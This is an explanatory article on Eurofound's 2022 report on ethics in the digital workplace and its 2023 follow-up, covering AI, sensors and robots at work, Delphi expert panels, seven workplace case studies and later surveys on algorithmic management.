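# Eurofound's "Ethics in the digital workplace" (2022) and its follow-up study of AI at work

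## What did Eurofound publish, and how was the research done?

Eurofound's *Ethics in the digital workplace*, published on 30 May 2022, reviews research, policy and debate on the ethical problems that artificial intelligence (AI), robots and sensors raise for people at work. Eurofound, a European Union agency that studies working life, based the report on published work and information from correspondents in the member states. Eurofound's sequel, *Ethical digitalisation at work* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Rodríguez Contreras, 2023), is easy to confuse with the 2022 report because they share a subject and some material. Only the sequel used expert panels, interviews and case studies, gathering views from governments, employers and trade unions and examining seven workplaces.

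### The agency

A Council regulation created Eurofound (the European Foundation for the Improvement of Living and Working Conditions) in 1975, and it is now based in Dublin with about 100 staff, according to Eurofound's *Who we are*. It is a "tripartite" agency, which means that governments, employers and trade unions share in running it. Each of the 27 member states has three seats on the management board, one each for government, employers and unions, and the European Commission has three more, according to Eurofound's *Stakeholders and partners*. The board adopts the agency's work programme, so employers and unions both have a say in what Eurofound studies.

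EU documents use the term "social partners" for these two sides, the trade unions and employer organisations that negotiate with each other and that governments consult on policy. Eurofound's *Social partners* explains that the Commission must consult them twice before it proposes a law on social policy, and that an agreement they reach between themselves can take effect at EU level through a Council decision. Eurofound addresses many of its recommendations on workplace technology to them.

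Eurofound is an advisory agency. The opening chapter of its 2019 governing regulation, *Objectives and tasks*, lists its tasks as comparing national policies, collecting data, carrying out or commissioning studies, and bringing governments and social partners together to exchange experience. The list includes no power to make rules, inspect companies or impose fines, and an employer who ignores Eurofound's reports breaks no law. The reports can still influence legislation, because EU institutions must take Eurofound's expertise into account before making policy decisions in areas where new studies are needed.

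### The 2022 review

Eurofound released "Ethics in the digital workplace" in May 2022. The 56-page report has four chapters and an annex on the Network of Eurofound Correspondents, researchers who report to the agency on developments in their own countries. Riso and colleagues later described the review as desk research and said the information on national debates, policies and regulation came from the correspondents.

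The first chapter covers the technologies and what employers use them for, including screening job applicants, "people analytics" (the statistical analysis of data about staff) and "emotional AI" (software that tries to infer how people feel). It ends with how COVID-19 affected the use of these technologies. The second chapter, on ethics, goes through rights in the EU Charter, the bill of rights that has bound the EU since 2009, and then through working conditions. The rights range from human dignity (Article 1) to the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial (Article 47). The third chapter covers policy debates and initiatives, and the fourth gives the conclusions.

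Five tables and one figure accompany the text. The tables cover:

- definitions of selected technologies
- ethical concerns about algorithms
- the relevance of ethical principles to each technology
- the fundamental rights that workplace technologies affect
- policy approaches to ethics in the EU and Norway

The figure covers the intensity of debate about the ethics of AI across the EU.

The review can show which problems researchers, governments and unions had raised by 2022, but not how common those problems were, because Eurofound collected no new evidence from workplaces for it.

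### The technologies

Riso and colleagues sort the technologies by how they affect work. *Automation* replaces human labour with machine labour for some tasks. *Digitisation* uses sensors to turn physical events into data that software can store and process, and other devices to turn data back into physical output. The third category is the coordination of work through online platforms. The 2023 report does not cover this category, freelancing or other self-employment.

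AI is a loose term for techniques that solve problems which would otherwise need a person. The most used is machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to predict or decide, without a programmer writing out each rule. A Danish unemployment fund, one of the seven workplaces in the 2023 report, uses machine learning to screen job applications and return routine feedback. Riso and colleagues mention ChatGPT in their definitions, but their fieldwork dates from 2021 and 2022, so the AI in both reports is mostly "narrow" AI, built to automate one specific task, rather than general-purpose chatbots.

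The internet of things (IoT) consists of connected sensors and devices that collect and transmit data. At work it includes wearables, small computers worn on the body that record employees' activities. A wearable can log where a warehouse worker walks and how long they stand still.

Advanced robots have sensors and more flexible programming than traditional industrial robots, so they can handle tasks that require more flexibility and accuracy. The automated guided vehicles at a container terminal in Hamburg are an example. Collaborative robots, or "cobots", are advanced robots that work alongside people in a shared space, such as those on a Finnish manufacturer's assembly lines.

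Robotic process automation is software that carries out repetitive, rule-based office tasks, such as those in the payroll office of the Swedish municipality of Södertälje. Despite the name, it involves no physical robot. Combined with AI, it can do work that requires some learning.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to allocate tasks, set schedules, or monitor and assess workers, whether or not the software counts as AI. A simple example is a program that draws up next week's shifts from a sales forecast. Riso (2024), the 2023 report's lead author, described a more elaborate version in *Ethical digitalisation at work*, a set of slides for a Dublin roundtable. The bottom layer is data about employees and operations, the middle layer is machine learning that analyses and predicts, and the top layer is generative AI that writes messages and personalised instructions. Together the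 layers can automate key management functions, in part or in full.

In practice these technologies overlap. A modern robot often has IoT sensors and a cloud connection, and the data it sends there may feed an AI system. A robot that a company buys to move boxes can therefore also collect information about the people who work next to it.

### Beyond compliance

The central claim of the 2022 report is that the ethics of workplace technology go well beyond legal compliance and include job quality. "Job quality" is Eurofound's measure of work as workers experience it, and covers autonomy, skills, health and safety, working time and prospects. For example, a company that introduces a scheduling system, collects only the data the law allows and tells its staff about it may have complied fully with data protection law. But if the system also leaves people with no say over the order of their tasks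 and a faster pace than before, Eurofound would still consider this an ethical problem, which a compliance check would miss.

Calling every effect on job quality "ethical" widens the subject a great deal, because almost any change in how a company organises work affects job quality, whether or not it involves a computer. Job quality is also a matter of degree, so it is unclear where ordinary management ends and an ethical failing begins. But these effects are probably most of what workers notice about a new system, and a debate confined to data protection would leave them out.

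Eurofound also warned that COVID-19 may have sped up the adoption of digital tools at work, in some cases with little thought for ethics. It saw a risk that employers could later use tools introduced against the virus to monitor and surveil staff. For example, a badge that warns two colleagues they are standing too close also records who stood next to whom. Eurofound called for a fresh assessment of how such tools affect job quality and workers' rights. More generally, it saw the uses of digital technology spreading beyond their original purpose while national laws lagged behind.

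Eurofound also complained that, although guidelines for the ethical use of technology had multiplied, it remained unclear which principles should take priority or how to implement, monitor and enforce them. Priority matters because the principles can conflict. For example, an employer who wants to know whether a recruitment tool disadvantages an ethnic minority needs data on applicants' ethnicity, but a strict reading of privacy would rule out collecting it. A guideline that lists fairness and privacy without ranking them does not resolve this conflict.

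### The 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI

Of all these guidelines, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) have the most official standing in the EU. Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group in June 2018 to draft the guidelines and make recommendations on policy and investment. The group published a first draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

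The group held that trustworthy AI should be *lawful*, complying with all applicable laws; *ethical*, respecting principles and values; and *robust*, both technically and in its social setting, because a system designed with good intentions can still do harm when it fails. The group derived seven requirements from these three components.

| Requirement | What the expert group asked for | Illustration at work |
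|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and oversee the system | A manager can check and overturn a shift plan that software has drawn up |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan | A cobot stops safely when one of its sensors fails |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, good-quality data and legitimate access to it | Line managers cannot browse the location records from a wearable |
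| Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations suited to the person concerned, and notice that an AI system is involved | Applicants learn that software ranks their CVs, and on what grounds |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for people with disabilities, and a role for those affected | A recruiter tests whether a screening tool marks women down |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefits for all, including future generations, and care for social and environmental effects | A company weighs what an automated depot will do to local employment |
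| Accountability | Clear responsibility, audits and a route to redress | A worker who loses a bonus because of a faulty score knows where to appeal |

The guidelines describe several forms of oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in each decision. A human "on the loop" watches the system run and steps in when necessary. A human "in command" controls the whole activity, including whether to use the system at all. The difference is considerable for workers, because oversight could mean a supervisor who approves every dismissal or one who briefly checks a dashboard once a week.

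The guidelines are voluntary. In July 2020, after a trial period with outside organisations, the group turned them into a self-assessment checklist for companies that build or use AI. This partly addresses Eurofound's complaint about implementation, but companies still assess themselves, and nobody enforces the result. The quality of work is not one of the seven requirements, although in its trial checklist the group asked companies that use AI in work processes whether they had considered how to divide tasks between the system and people.

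### How the 2022 review fed the 2023 report

Eurofound published *Ethical digitalisation at work* on 12 September 2023. Riso and colleagues based it on the seven case studies, two Delphi studies (surveys in which experts rate statements over several rounds to find where they agree), and 58 interviews with governments, employer organisations and trade unions.

Riso and colleagues used the interviews to update the information on national policies that correspondents had supplied for the 2022 review. They also used the review to choose where to interview. All nine countries except Poland were among those where the review had found the debate on digital work to be most prominent and longest standing. This choice makes sense for finding people with developed views, but the interviews provide little information about countries where the debate had barely started.

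The strongest link is the first expert panel, whose statements Riso and colleagues drafted largely from the desk research for the 2022 report. Some of the panel's results date from 2021, so Eurofound was evidently using that research before publishing it. The experts' agreement with a statement is not wholly independent confirmation of the review, because Eurofound had already drawn the point from the literature. However, the experts could comment on each statement, and Riso and colleagues revised some of the statements for the second round. The experts themselves raised the right to freedom of expression as one that AI and the IoT might threaten, and the panel reached consensus on it in the second round.

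## Which rights and principles did the experts think were at risk?

The experts Riso and colleagues consulted for the 2023 report thought AI could threaten more of workers' rights than connected sensors (the IoT) or advanced robots could. They agreed that principles such as transparency, human oversight and accountability matter at work, but often objected to how the researchers had worded them. These results come from two Delphi studies, each ending with 16 people.

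### How the two panels worked

Between the rounds of a Delphi study, the experts see a summary of the group's answers, which they can consider when they rate the statements again. They answer anonymously and have no direct contact, which limits the influence of dominant individuals. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for health researchers, traces the method to Dalkey and Helmer's work in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

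Riso and colleagues ran each study online in two rounds. The experts rated every statement on a five-point scale. A statement reached consensus if at least 75% of the panel agreed with it. After the first round, the researchers reworded some statements and added others based on the experts' comments, then asked the panel to rate them.

The members of the ethics panel were academics, some with legal backgrounds, who study work and the ethics of technology. They considered AI, the internet of things and advanced robots. The members of the technology panel had technical knowledge of AI and considered only machine learning.

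| | Ethics panel | Technology panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts invited | 83 | 200 |
| Took part in round one | 21 | 23 |
| Took part in round two | 16 | 16 |
| Consensus in round one | 27 of 33 items | 16 of 18 items |
| Consensus in round two | 19 of 27 items | 12 of 16 items |

If all 16 experts answered in the final round, a statement needed 12 votes (75%) for consensus. One person's change of mind could decide the result, because 11 votes (69%) fell short. Twelve people are about 14% of the number invited to the ethics panel and 6% of the number invited to the technology panel.

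### The rights

The ethics panel identified seven rights, or pairs of related rights, that workplace technology could put at risk. AI could affect all seven, the IoT six and advanced robots three.

| Right in the EU Charter | AI | IoT | Robots | Example of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity (Article 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Machines take over the complex, meaningful parts of a job |
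| Integrity of the person (Article 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Constant monitoring causes anxiety, or a robot sets a stressful pace |
| Liberty and security (Article 6) | Yes | Yes | No | Managers use detailed data to tighten their control |
| Privacy and data protection (Articles 7 and 8) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Systems record what workers do and where they go |
| Freedom of expression (Article 11) | Yes | Yes | No | Workers hold back online in case an employer's software scans their posts |
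| Association and collective bargaining (Articles 12 and 28) | Yes | Yes | No | Data about workers shifts power towards the employer |
| Non-discrimination (Article 21) | Yes | No | No | Software learns biases about gender, age or race |

Riso and colleagues use "human dignity" broadly, to include people's ability to control their own actions. The experts thought many workers would welcome the automation of dull, repetitive tasks. But if machines take over the difficult and satisfying ones, workers may lose the sense that their job has value in itself, and with it some of their self-esteem.

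The experts linked non-discrimination only to AI, because software can learn biases from data. In practice the distinction is less clear because the technologies overlap. For example, a sensor may record that a worker took nine minutes to fetch a box, and a model trained on past records may then rate that as poor performance. An employer could also discriminate using sensors without AI, by setting a fixed walking speed that some disabled workers cannot reach.

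The panel considered the right to fair and just working conditions (Article 31) separately, in its questions on job quality. The panel's list does not include the right to an effective remedy (Article 47), which Eurofound's 2022 review covered, but the experts agreed that hidden sensors make it harder for workers to contest decisions based on the data.

### The principles

The ethics panel reached consensus on five principles for AI: explainability, trustworthiness, transparency, human oversight, and accountability and responsibility. For the IoT, it agreed on transparency, accountability and responsibility, and trust. The technology panel endorsed ten principles for machine learning. These cover all four principles in the European Commission's 2019 guidelines (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability).

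One of the ten, "data semantic integrity", means that developers should not train a system on data from one setting and then use it in another where the same observations mean something different. For example, a long telephone call may suggest slow work in a sales team but good work on a crisis line, so a model trained on the sales team would wrongly rate the crisis line's staff as slow.

The statement on trustworthiness followed the 2019 standard that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The ethics panel accepted the statement, but some members thought that whether a system is ethical depends on how and in what context people use it, not on the system itself. If they are right, an employer cannot rely on a supplier's assurance that a product is "ethical AI".

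### Privacy

Wearables and other IoT devices have extended the monitoring of workers beyond performance to location, movements, physiology and feelings. The ethics panel thought the risk to privacy was higher where employers use AI and the IoT to track workers. Robots also collect personal data as a by-product of production, and it is unclear whether employers may legitimately use this data to monitor staff.

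Remote and hybrid work increases the risk because people use the same devices for their jobs and their private lives. Software that logs activity on a laptop may capture a message to a doctor along with the day's invoices, and a hacker who breaks into the laptop can read both.

Riso and colleagues use digital tracking to show how much a technology's purpose matters. Tracking can be ethically desirable when it protects workers in hazardous places, but it is questionable when its only purpose is to check attendance and productivity. Suppose a chemical plant gives its workers location badges so that rescuers can find them after a leak. The same badges record how long each person spends in the canteen, and the plant could start using those records in appraisals without changing the badges. An ethical review when the plant bought the badges would not catch this. The experts therefore wanted ethical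 principles to apply throughout a system's life, including when an employer finds a new use for it.

Telling workers about tracking is necessary but does not guarantee their trust. According to the ethics panel, trust also depends on how managers give workers feedback from the tracking data, and whether they do so without questioning workers' competence, commitment or honesty.

The technology panel did not reach consensus on a proposed statement about "privacy by design", which means building privacy protection into a system from the start. The experts generally saw privacy by design as a promising way to make developers pay attention to privacy, but they objected that the statement put too much emphasis on legal compliance. Some added that without meaningful regulation and a company culture that values ethics, it would serve as a slogan or as cover for "ethics washing", in which a company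 makes a show of ethics without changing what it does.

### Human oversight

Both panels agreed that people should oversee AI systems. The technology panel endorsed the principle that humans, not algorithms, should ultimately control the relevant decisions and take responsibility for them. The statement given to the ethics panel also linked supervisory controls to a thorough understanding of how the technology works. Most of that panel disputed this link, arguing that a worker can supervise a system without understanding it.

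The experts' reasons were that a thorough explanation may not be possible, that the system's calculations may keep changing as it gathers data, and that people may be unable to keep up with its speed. For example, a supervisor may have the power to reject any shift plan the software proposes. But if she cannot see why it assigned one worker to every Sunday shift, she will have trouble telling a sensible plan from a faulty one.

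People often call machine learning a "black box" because even its developers may not fully understand how a system reaches its results. The results can be hard to predict even when the developers know all the settings. Riso and colleagues accept that this casts doubt on how far a human can be "in the loop". But they also cite the business ethicists D'Cruz and colleagues (2022), who argued that technologies designed to be inscrutable have more to do with corporate power than technical need. On that view, a company that says nobody can explain its system may be avoiding responsibility for a choice it made.

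What counts as an explanation also depends on who needs it. Access to the source code may be enough for a developer to check that a system works as intended, but it would mean little to most workers or their representatives. The ethics panel agreed that workers have the right to ask which parameters, such as punctuality or sales, a machine uses in a decision. An employer could provide this more easily than a full account of the calculation. Companies may still resist giving details, to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming the system.

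### Fairness

A system trained on past decisions can repeat their biases without anyone intending it to. A well-known example is an experimental recruitment tool at Amazon. A team had been building it since 2014 to review CVs and rate applicants from one to five stars (Dastin, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, 2018). The team trained it on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018). By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

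Amazon's AI-based hiring tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's organisation, and favoured "masculine" language. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* recounts that Amazon edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral, but abandoned it by early 2017 because the company could not be sure it would not learn other ways to discriminate. A tool that ignores such terms can still discriminate, because other details in a CV, such as a sport or a career break, can also indicate a person's sex.

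Amazon may not have closed the project only because of bias. The tool was also returning results almost at random, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Because the tool was experimental, the case is better evidence of how bias gets into software than of how many applicants it harms.

Most members of the technology panel rejected the idea that developers should deal with algorithmic discrimination solely through design. They accepted that statistical techniques can correct part of it. Developers can adjust the data before training, change the training, or correct the predictions afterwards. But the data reflects inequalities in society, and developers bring their own values and biases to the work even when they try to be objective. Software companies also have commercial interests that may differ from those of the workers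 their products assess. Riso and colleagues conclude that companies need both internal controls and audits by independent experts.

Collecting more data does not solve the problem either, because a million hiring records can be as biased as a thousand. Riso and colleagues mention Google Flu Trends, a service that used internet searches to estimate the spread of flu and overestimated it despite having a large amount of data.

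The experts also thought AI could make workplaces fairer. An employer could use it to check human decisions on hiring, promotion and pay for biases that managers do not know they have. Amazon's old hiring records, though a poor model for choosing new staff, could have been useful for studying how the company had hired in the past.

### Autonomy

The ethics panel agreed that AI can change who allocates tasks, and that this may reduce what workers can do on their own initiative. Some experts objected that workers do not necessarily lose autonomy when software assigns tasks or draws up schedules, because managers usually make those decisions anyway. In their view, AI changes how management decides, and line managers and supervisors may lose power instead.

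Whether software that schedules or assigns work reduces workers' autonomy depends on who made those decisions before. If a team of nurses has always arranged its own shifts, scheduling software takes that decision away from them. A warehouse worker whose foreman used to hand out the jobs loses no such decision, but may lose the chance to ask for a lighter job on a bad day. That chance matters to job quality, even though it is not autonomy in the strict sense.

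The experts expected the IoT to make planning more accurate. They thought it might move some people from manual work to supervision and analysis, while others, particularly in production, might end up following instructions from a digital system. Advanced robots can relieve people of heavy and repetitive work, but the experts agreed that workers could be left in a secondary role, watching the machines and handling exceptions, and feel powerless as a result. This complicates the case for human oversight, because overseeing a machine all day may be a poor job.

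The panel also agreed that all three technologies may increase the pace of work, largely because they make it easy to measure people against targets. It reached no consensus on whether the technologies would have good or bad effects on the length and arrangement of working time.

### Who answers for a wrong decision?

The experts thought that machines should not be held accountable for their decisions, but they did not settle who should be. Riso and colleagues mention the employer, the producer and the user as candidates, without choosing among them. If software wrongly flagged a worker as unproductive and she lost her bonus, for example, these would be the employer that chose the system, the company that built it and the colleague in human resources who acted on its output.

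It can be hard to establish whose mistake caused harm, because a modern AI system may combine software and data from many suppliers, act partly on its own and give results that nobody can fully explain. The technology panel wanted mechanisms for assigning responsibility before and after a system goes into use. It also favoured procedures for redress, ethics training for developers and managers, and regular checks against ethical criteria. The experts said developers usually spot ethical problems through intuition and knowledge of guidelines, without a systematic assessment.

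### How reliable are the panels' results?

Eurofound's panels were smaller than most. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies and found a median of 31 experts in the first round and 26 in the last. The studies' median threshold for consensus was 75%, the same as Eurofound's. But small panels can still be useful. *Understanding occupational safety and health surveillance*, a Delphi study that began with ten experts, cites research suggesting that reliability falls quickly below six members and improves only slowly above about 12.

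The low participation is a more serious weakness. Three-quarters of the people invited to the ethics panel and almost nine in ten of those invited to the technology panel never took part. Those who accepted may have been more worried about workplace technology than those who did not. The 2023 report lists the organisations interviewed but does not name the panellists, so readers cannot judge the balance of views.

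Five more experts then left the ethics panel between the rounds, and seven more left the technology panel. *Determining Possible Professionals and Respective Roles and Responsibilities*, a Delphi survey about elder abuse, points out that agreement can look stronger than it is if people leave because the rest of the group disagrees with them. It is unknown whether this happened in Eurofound's panels.

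Eurofound also chose its experts for their academic or technical knowledge, not for experience of working under these systems. About a quarter of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed included people directly affected by the subject, such as patients. Eurofound's panels could similarly have included warehouse pickers or call-centre staff. Trade unions and employees took part in its interviews and case studies but did not rate the panels' statements.

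The wording of the ethics panel's statements is a problem, as is their origin in Eurofound's own 2022 review. Some were long, and the one on accountability in AI has more than 60 words and combines several claims. An expert who accepts only some of those claims cannot express that in a single rating. Schifano and Niederberger cite a recommended limit of 25 words, and research finding that long, abstract statements make it harder to form a judgement.

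This may explain why Riso and colleagues count the statements on human oversight and accountability as agreed, although most of the experts objected to part of each. The consensus on these two statements is best understood as agreement that each principle matters, not as support for every claim in the statement.

The experts disputed some of Eurofound's proposals and suggested others, including trust as a principle for the IoT. The ethics panel did not reach consensus on six of 33 items in the first round and eight of 27 in the second, while the technology panel did not reach it on two of 18 and four of 16. The experts' comments are often more informative than their votes, because they show whether a disagreement was about wording, as with privacy by design, or substance, as with bias.

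Twelve of 16 academics agreed that AI may intensify the pace of work, but even unanimous agreement would not show how often this or the other harms occur. It could be happening in one warehouse in a hundred or in most of them, and finding out would require evidence from the warehouses.

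## What happened in real workplaces, and what do later surveys show?

In the seven workplaces that Riso and colleagues studied for the 2023 report, automation mostly took over repetitive or heavy tasks and had not yet eliminated jobs. None of the workplaces had an explicit policy on the ethics of technology. None had introduced its system to manage staff, so the cases provide little evidence about AI in management. Later surveys cover that subject better. In 2024, about one in five EU employees said that a computer program monitored their performance, and these employees tended to report more strain at work.

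### The seven workplaces

The researchers mainly interviewed innovation and line managers, employee representatives, and employees who regularly used the technology. They also read company web pages and internal documents.

| Workplace | Employees | Technology | Staff representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynred, infrared technology, France | 1,037 | AI for quality control and for routing IT helpdesk requests | Works council |
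| Container Terminal Altenwerder, Hamburg | 550 | Automated guided vehicles and other automated systems | Works council and union |
| Municipality of Södertälje, Sweden | 6,500 | Robotic process automation in payroll, and an AI chatbot for the public | Union |
| Medical device manufacturer, Finland (anonymous) | 656 | Cobots on assembly lines | Union and safety representatives |
| Orange España, telecoms, Madrid | 2,065 | Robotic process automation in many departments | Works council and unions |
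| Wicro Plastics, Netherlands | 150 | Robots that allow unmanned production on assembly lines | Works council |
| Civiløkonomernes A-kasse, unemployment fund, Copenhagen | 100 | Machine learning that gives feedback on job applications | Informal staff committee |

All seven workplaces wanted to become more efficient and productive, often because of competition or a shortage of workers. Several also hoped that more rewarding work would help them keep staff. Riso and colleagues describe the cases as exploratory and warn that they do not represent other workplaces, even those of the same size, sector or country.

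### Automated feedback at a Danish unemployment fund

Civiløkonomernes A-kasse pays its members an income if they become unemployed. Its 25 to 30 careers advisers also comment on members' CVs and job applications. Commenting took a lot of time, and members increasingly wanted quick answers, often outside office hours. Management therefore introduced a machine-learning system called Instant Feedback, which screens applications, returns routine comments and matches members with job advertisements.

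The advisers explained how they gave good feedback, and the fund turned their advice into standard rules that it built into the system. One such rule might be that a CV should give the dates of each job. The fund tested the system thoroughly before launching it.

At first the advisers feared the system would make their work less valuable, and they did not know who would be accountable for poor advice. Their concerns eased as they helped design it and saw that it would handle only routine feedback. Riso and colleagues conclude that the advisers' jobs improved because they could spend more time on individual advice and coaching.

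The main safeguards were the testing, the advisers' involvement and compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Management also addressed concerns directly with staff. But the fund's digital strategy did not cover ethics as a separate topic.

Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool also analysed CVs, but it scored candidates for an employer, while the Danish system gives candidates advice they can ignore. The stakes are lower, although bad advice could still lose someone an interview. The researchers mainly interviewed the fund's staff, so the case provides little evidence of whether members found the feedback useful or fair.

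### Software robots at Orange España

Orange España, the Spanish subsidiary of the French telecoms company Orange, uses robotic process automation in departments including human resources, customer care and finance. It adopted the technology to stay competitive, and to attract and keep skilled employees by relieving them of tedious work.

An internal unit called the Robot Factory oversees the software. Employees suggest processes in their own departments that a robot could take over, such as copying figures from one system to another. The Robot Factory assesses the risks, mainly to data privacy and security, and runs a pilot. Employees who complete an optional course are licensed to build robots themselves for non-critical processes. The Robot Factory coaches them and audits every robot monthly for misuse and faults.

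Glitches can be stressful for employees who no longer do a task by hand and have lost the skill. This is one reason the Robot Factory does not fully automate any process and makes sure that the people in charge can still do some of the work manually. Keeping these skills also helps people oversee the robots, because someone who knows how to do a task is more likely to notice when a robot does it wrong.

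Whether the assessment counts a process as critical depends on the data involved, the process's importance to the company and how important the responsible manager considers it. The assessment is limited because these factors do not include the effect on employees' jobs.

A collective agreement commits Orange España to training all employees continuously, and unions and the works council have seats on a committee that evaluates the company's training. In 2021, the parent company also set up a council of 11 independent experts to write ethics guidelines for data and AI. But nobody at the Madrid site explicitly mentioned the guidelines, which suggests that headquarters policy may have little influence on the people who build the robots.

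### What workers gained and lost

Workers benefited at the other sites too. Wicro Plastics automated only simple manual tasks and left quality control to people. Its operators felt they made more decisions themselves, and product quality improved. In Hamburg, terminal operators moved to a control room, where they had less stress and no longer did physically demanding work. Södertälje's software robots eased the payroll office's workload on its busiest days, when it pays salaries.

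Contact-centre staff, who could correct the chatbot's answers, liked the town's chatbot. But it did not reduce their phone calls, because residents mostly used it in the evenings and at weekends.

The Finnish manufacturer had more trouble. It had to put its first cobot in a cage to meet safety standards, although cobots are supposed to work alongside people. The cobots were more accurate than people but slower, which frustrated some workers. Operators depended on engineers to solve technical problems and felt powerless when something went wrong. Some operators with years of experience also doubted that a cobot could match the quality of their work. The company let employees choose whether to work with the cobots.

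Work did not become more intense at any of the three sites with advanced robots, contrary to the ethics panel's fears. Three sites are too few to settle the question, but they show that automation can also slow work down.

Job losses may still come. Managers at all seven sites planned more automation, which in some cases was likely to reduce the number of jobs. Employees in Hamburg supported automation only with some job security, which they had obtained through an agreement protecting employment until 2035.

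### Missing ethics policies

The seven workplaces complied with the GDPR and safety rules, but none used explicit ethical policies, procedures or guidelines at any stage of introducing the technology. Riso and colleagues found that principles such as accountability, transparency and human oversight were only loosely part of technical procedures or training.

A workplace can have useful safeguards without calling them ethics. The Finnish manufacturer assesses how any new technology will affect physical and psychological conditions at work. At Lynred, a committee of managers considers working conditions when it chooses between digital projects that employees have proposed. But a procedure designed for one kind of risk can miss others. For example, a privacy check on a payroll robot would not reveal problems like those in Södertälje, where payroll staff were losing their skills and some did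 not consider supervising robots part of their job.

Riso and colleagues also cite surveys that point in the same direction:

- In a 2022 Deloitte survey of 1,794 business and technical professionals worldwide, nearly 90% said they had no ethical framework to guide the development and use of technology.
- In a 2020 survey of 620 Belgian business leaders by the consultancy Avanade, about 70% had no policy on the ethical use of AI tools, and 33% thought their tools had probably produced unethical decisions.
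- According to Danish government figures from 2022, 78% of the country's small and medium-sized companies had no policy or guidelines on data ethics.

Deloitte and Avanade sell advice on technology, so they have a commercial interest in finding that companies need more of it. The surveys also asked about different things and are now several years old. Still, they make it less likely that the seven workplaces were unusual in lacking a policy.

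### Did any of the systems manage workers?

None of the seven workplaces introduced its system mainly to manage workers. Lynred's helpdesk software comes closest, because it allocates work by sending each request to a specialised IT team. A support team used to do this by hand, and management thought the monotony was one reason so many people left. The Danish system assesses job applications from the fund's members, not its employees. Södertälje's payroll robot handles staff data, but it supports human decisions rather than replacing them.

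Riso and colleagues report that all seven workplaces anonymised the data from their automated processes and did not use it to monitor employees' performance. The cases therefore could not test many of the ethics panel's concerns, such as constant tracking and biased assessments. A careers adviser who welcomes software that comments on CVs might feel very differently about software that assesses their own work.

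Many workers also feared monitoring. In a 2018 survey by BCG GAMMA and Ipsos, which Riso and colleagues cite, an average of 78% of respondents in France, Germany and Spain saw a danger that AI would bring more control and surveillance to their workplace, while 67% saw a danger of job losses.

AI systems for managing staff were rare when the researchers did their fieldwork. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 28.5% of large companies used AI in 2021. About 11% of those, or roughly 3% of all large companies, used it for human resources or recruitment. These figures exclude simpler programs that schedule or monitor workers without AI.

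### How common is algorithmic management?

Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the agency's 2024 working conditions survey, in which 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that it allocated their tasks and 10% that it determined their working hours. These practices were most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport and storage. Clerical workers, technicians, and plant and machine operators reported them most often.

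The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran its own survey, AIM-WORK, in 2024 and 2025. It covered more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states (European Commission, 2025). About 30% used AI tools at work, mostly for tasks such as writing and translation, and 37% said their employer used AI or other tools to monitor working hours. More intrusive monitoring was less common. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* puts camera monitoring at 14% and monitoring of calls or emails at 12%.

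The Flash Eurobarometer, an EU opinion poll published in October 2026, surveyed employers at small and medium-sized companies and "mid-caps", the next size up. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. Three-quarters thought these tools would improve job quality, but 49% did not trust them for decisions about staff.

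The poll also gives figures of 47% for customer service, 36% for monitoring performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. EUbusiness presents the 36% as a share of all the companies interviewed, while The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) presents all three as shares of the companies that use the tools. Only the second reading makes sense, because just 42% of all the companies use the tools at all, which is less than the 47% given for customer service. So about 15% of all the companies interviewed use the tools to monitor performance and productivity.

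In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. Even so, EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, concluded that most current systems assist managers without replacing them but often make work more intense. For example, a manager may approve every shift plan without questioning how much work the software has fitted into each shift.

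General AI use has grown quickly since the 2023 report. Among companies with at least ten employees, it rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat data. According to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026), the European Central Bank had reported by November 2026 that 44% of employed people in its euro area consumer survey used AI at least weekly, and about 18% daily. These figures do not measure algorithmic management, because they cover uses such as drafting a letter with a chatbot.

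### Why the percentages cannot be compared directly

All three surveys have a figure for monitoring, but each counts something different.

| Survey | Share of whom? | What counts as monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofound, 2024 | Employees | A computer program monitors their performance | 19% |
| AIM-WORK, 2024–2025 | Workers | The employer uses AI or other tools to monitor working hours | 37% |
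| Flash Eurobarometer, 2026 | Smaller and mid-sized companies that use AI or algorithmic management | The company uses these tools to monitor performance and productivity | 36% |

The AIM-WORK figure could include an office worker who clocks in with an electronic card, even if no program measures that worker's performance. The Eurobarometer figure counts companies, so a company that monitors one department counts as much as one that monitors everybody. That poll also leaves out the largest companies, which employ many workers and, in Eurostat's 2021 data, were the most likely to use AI.

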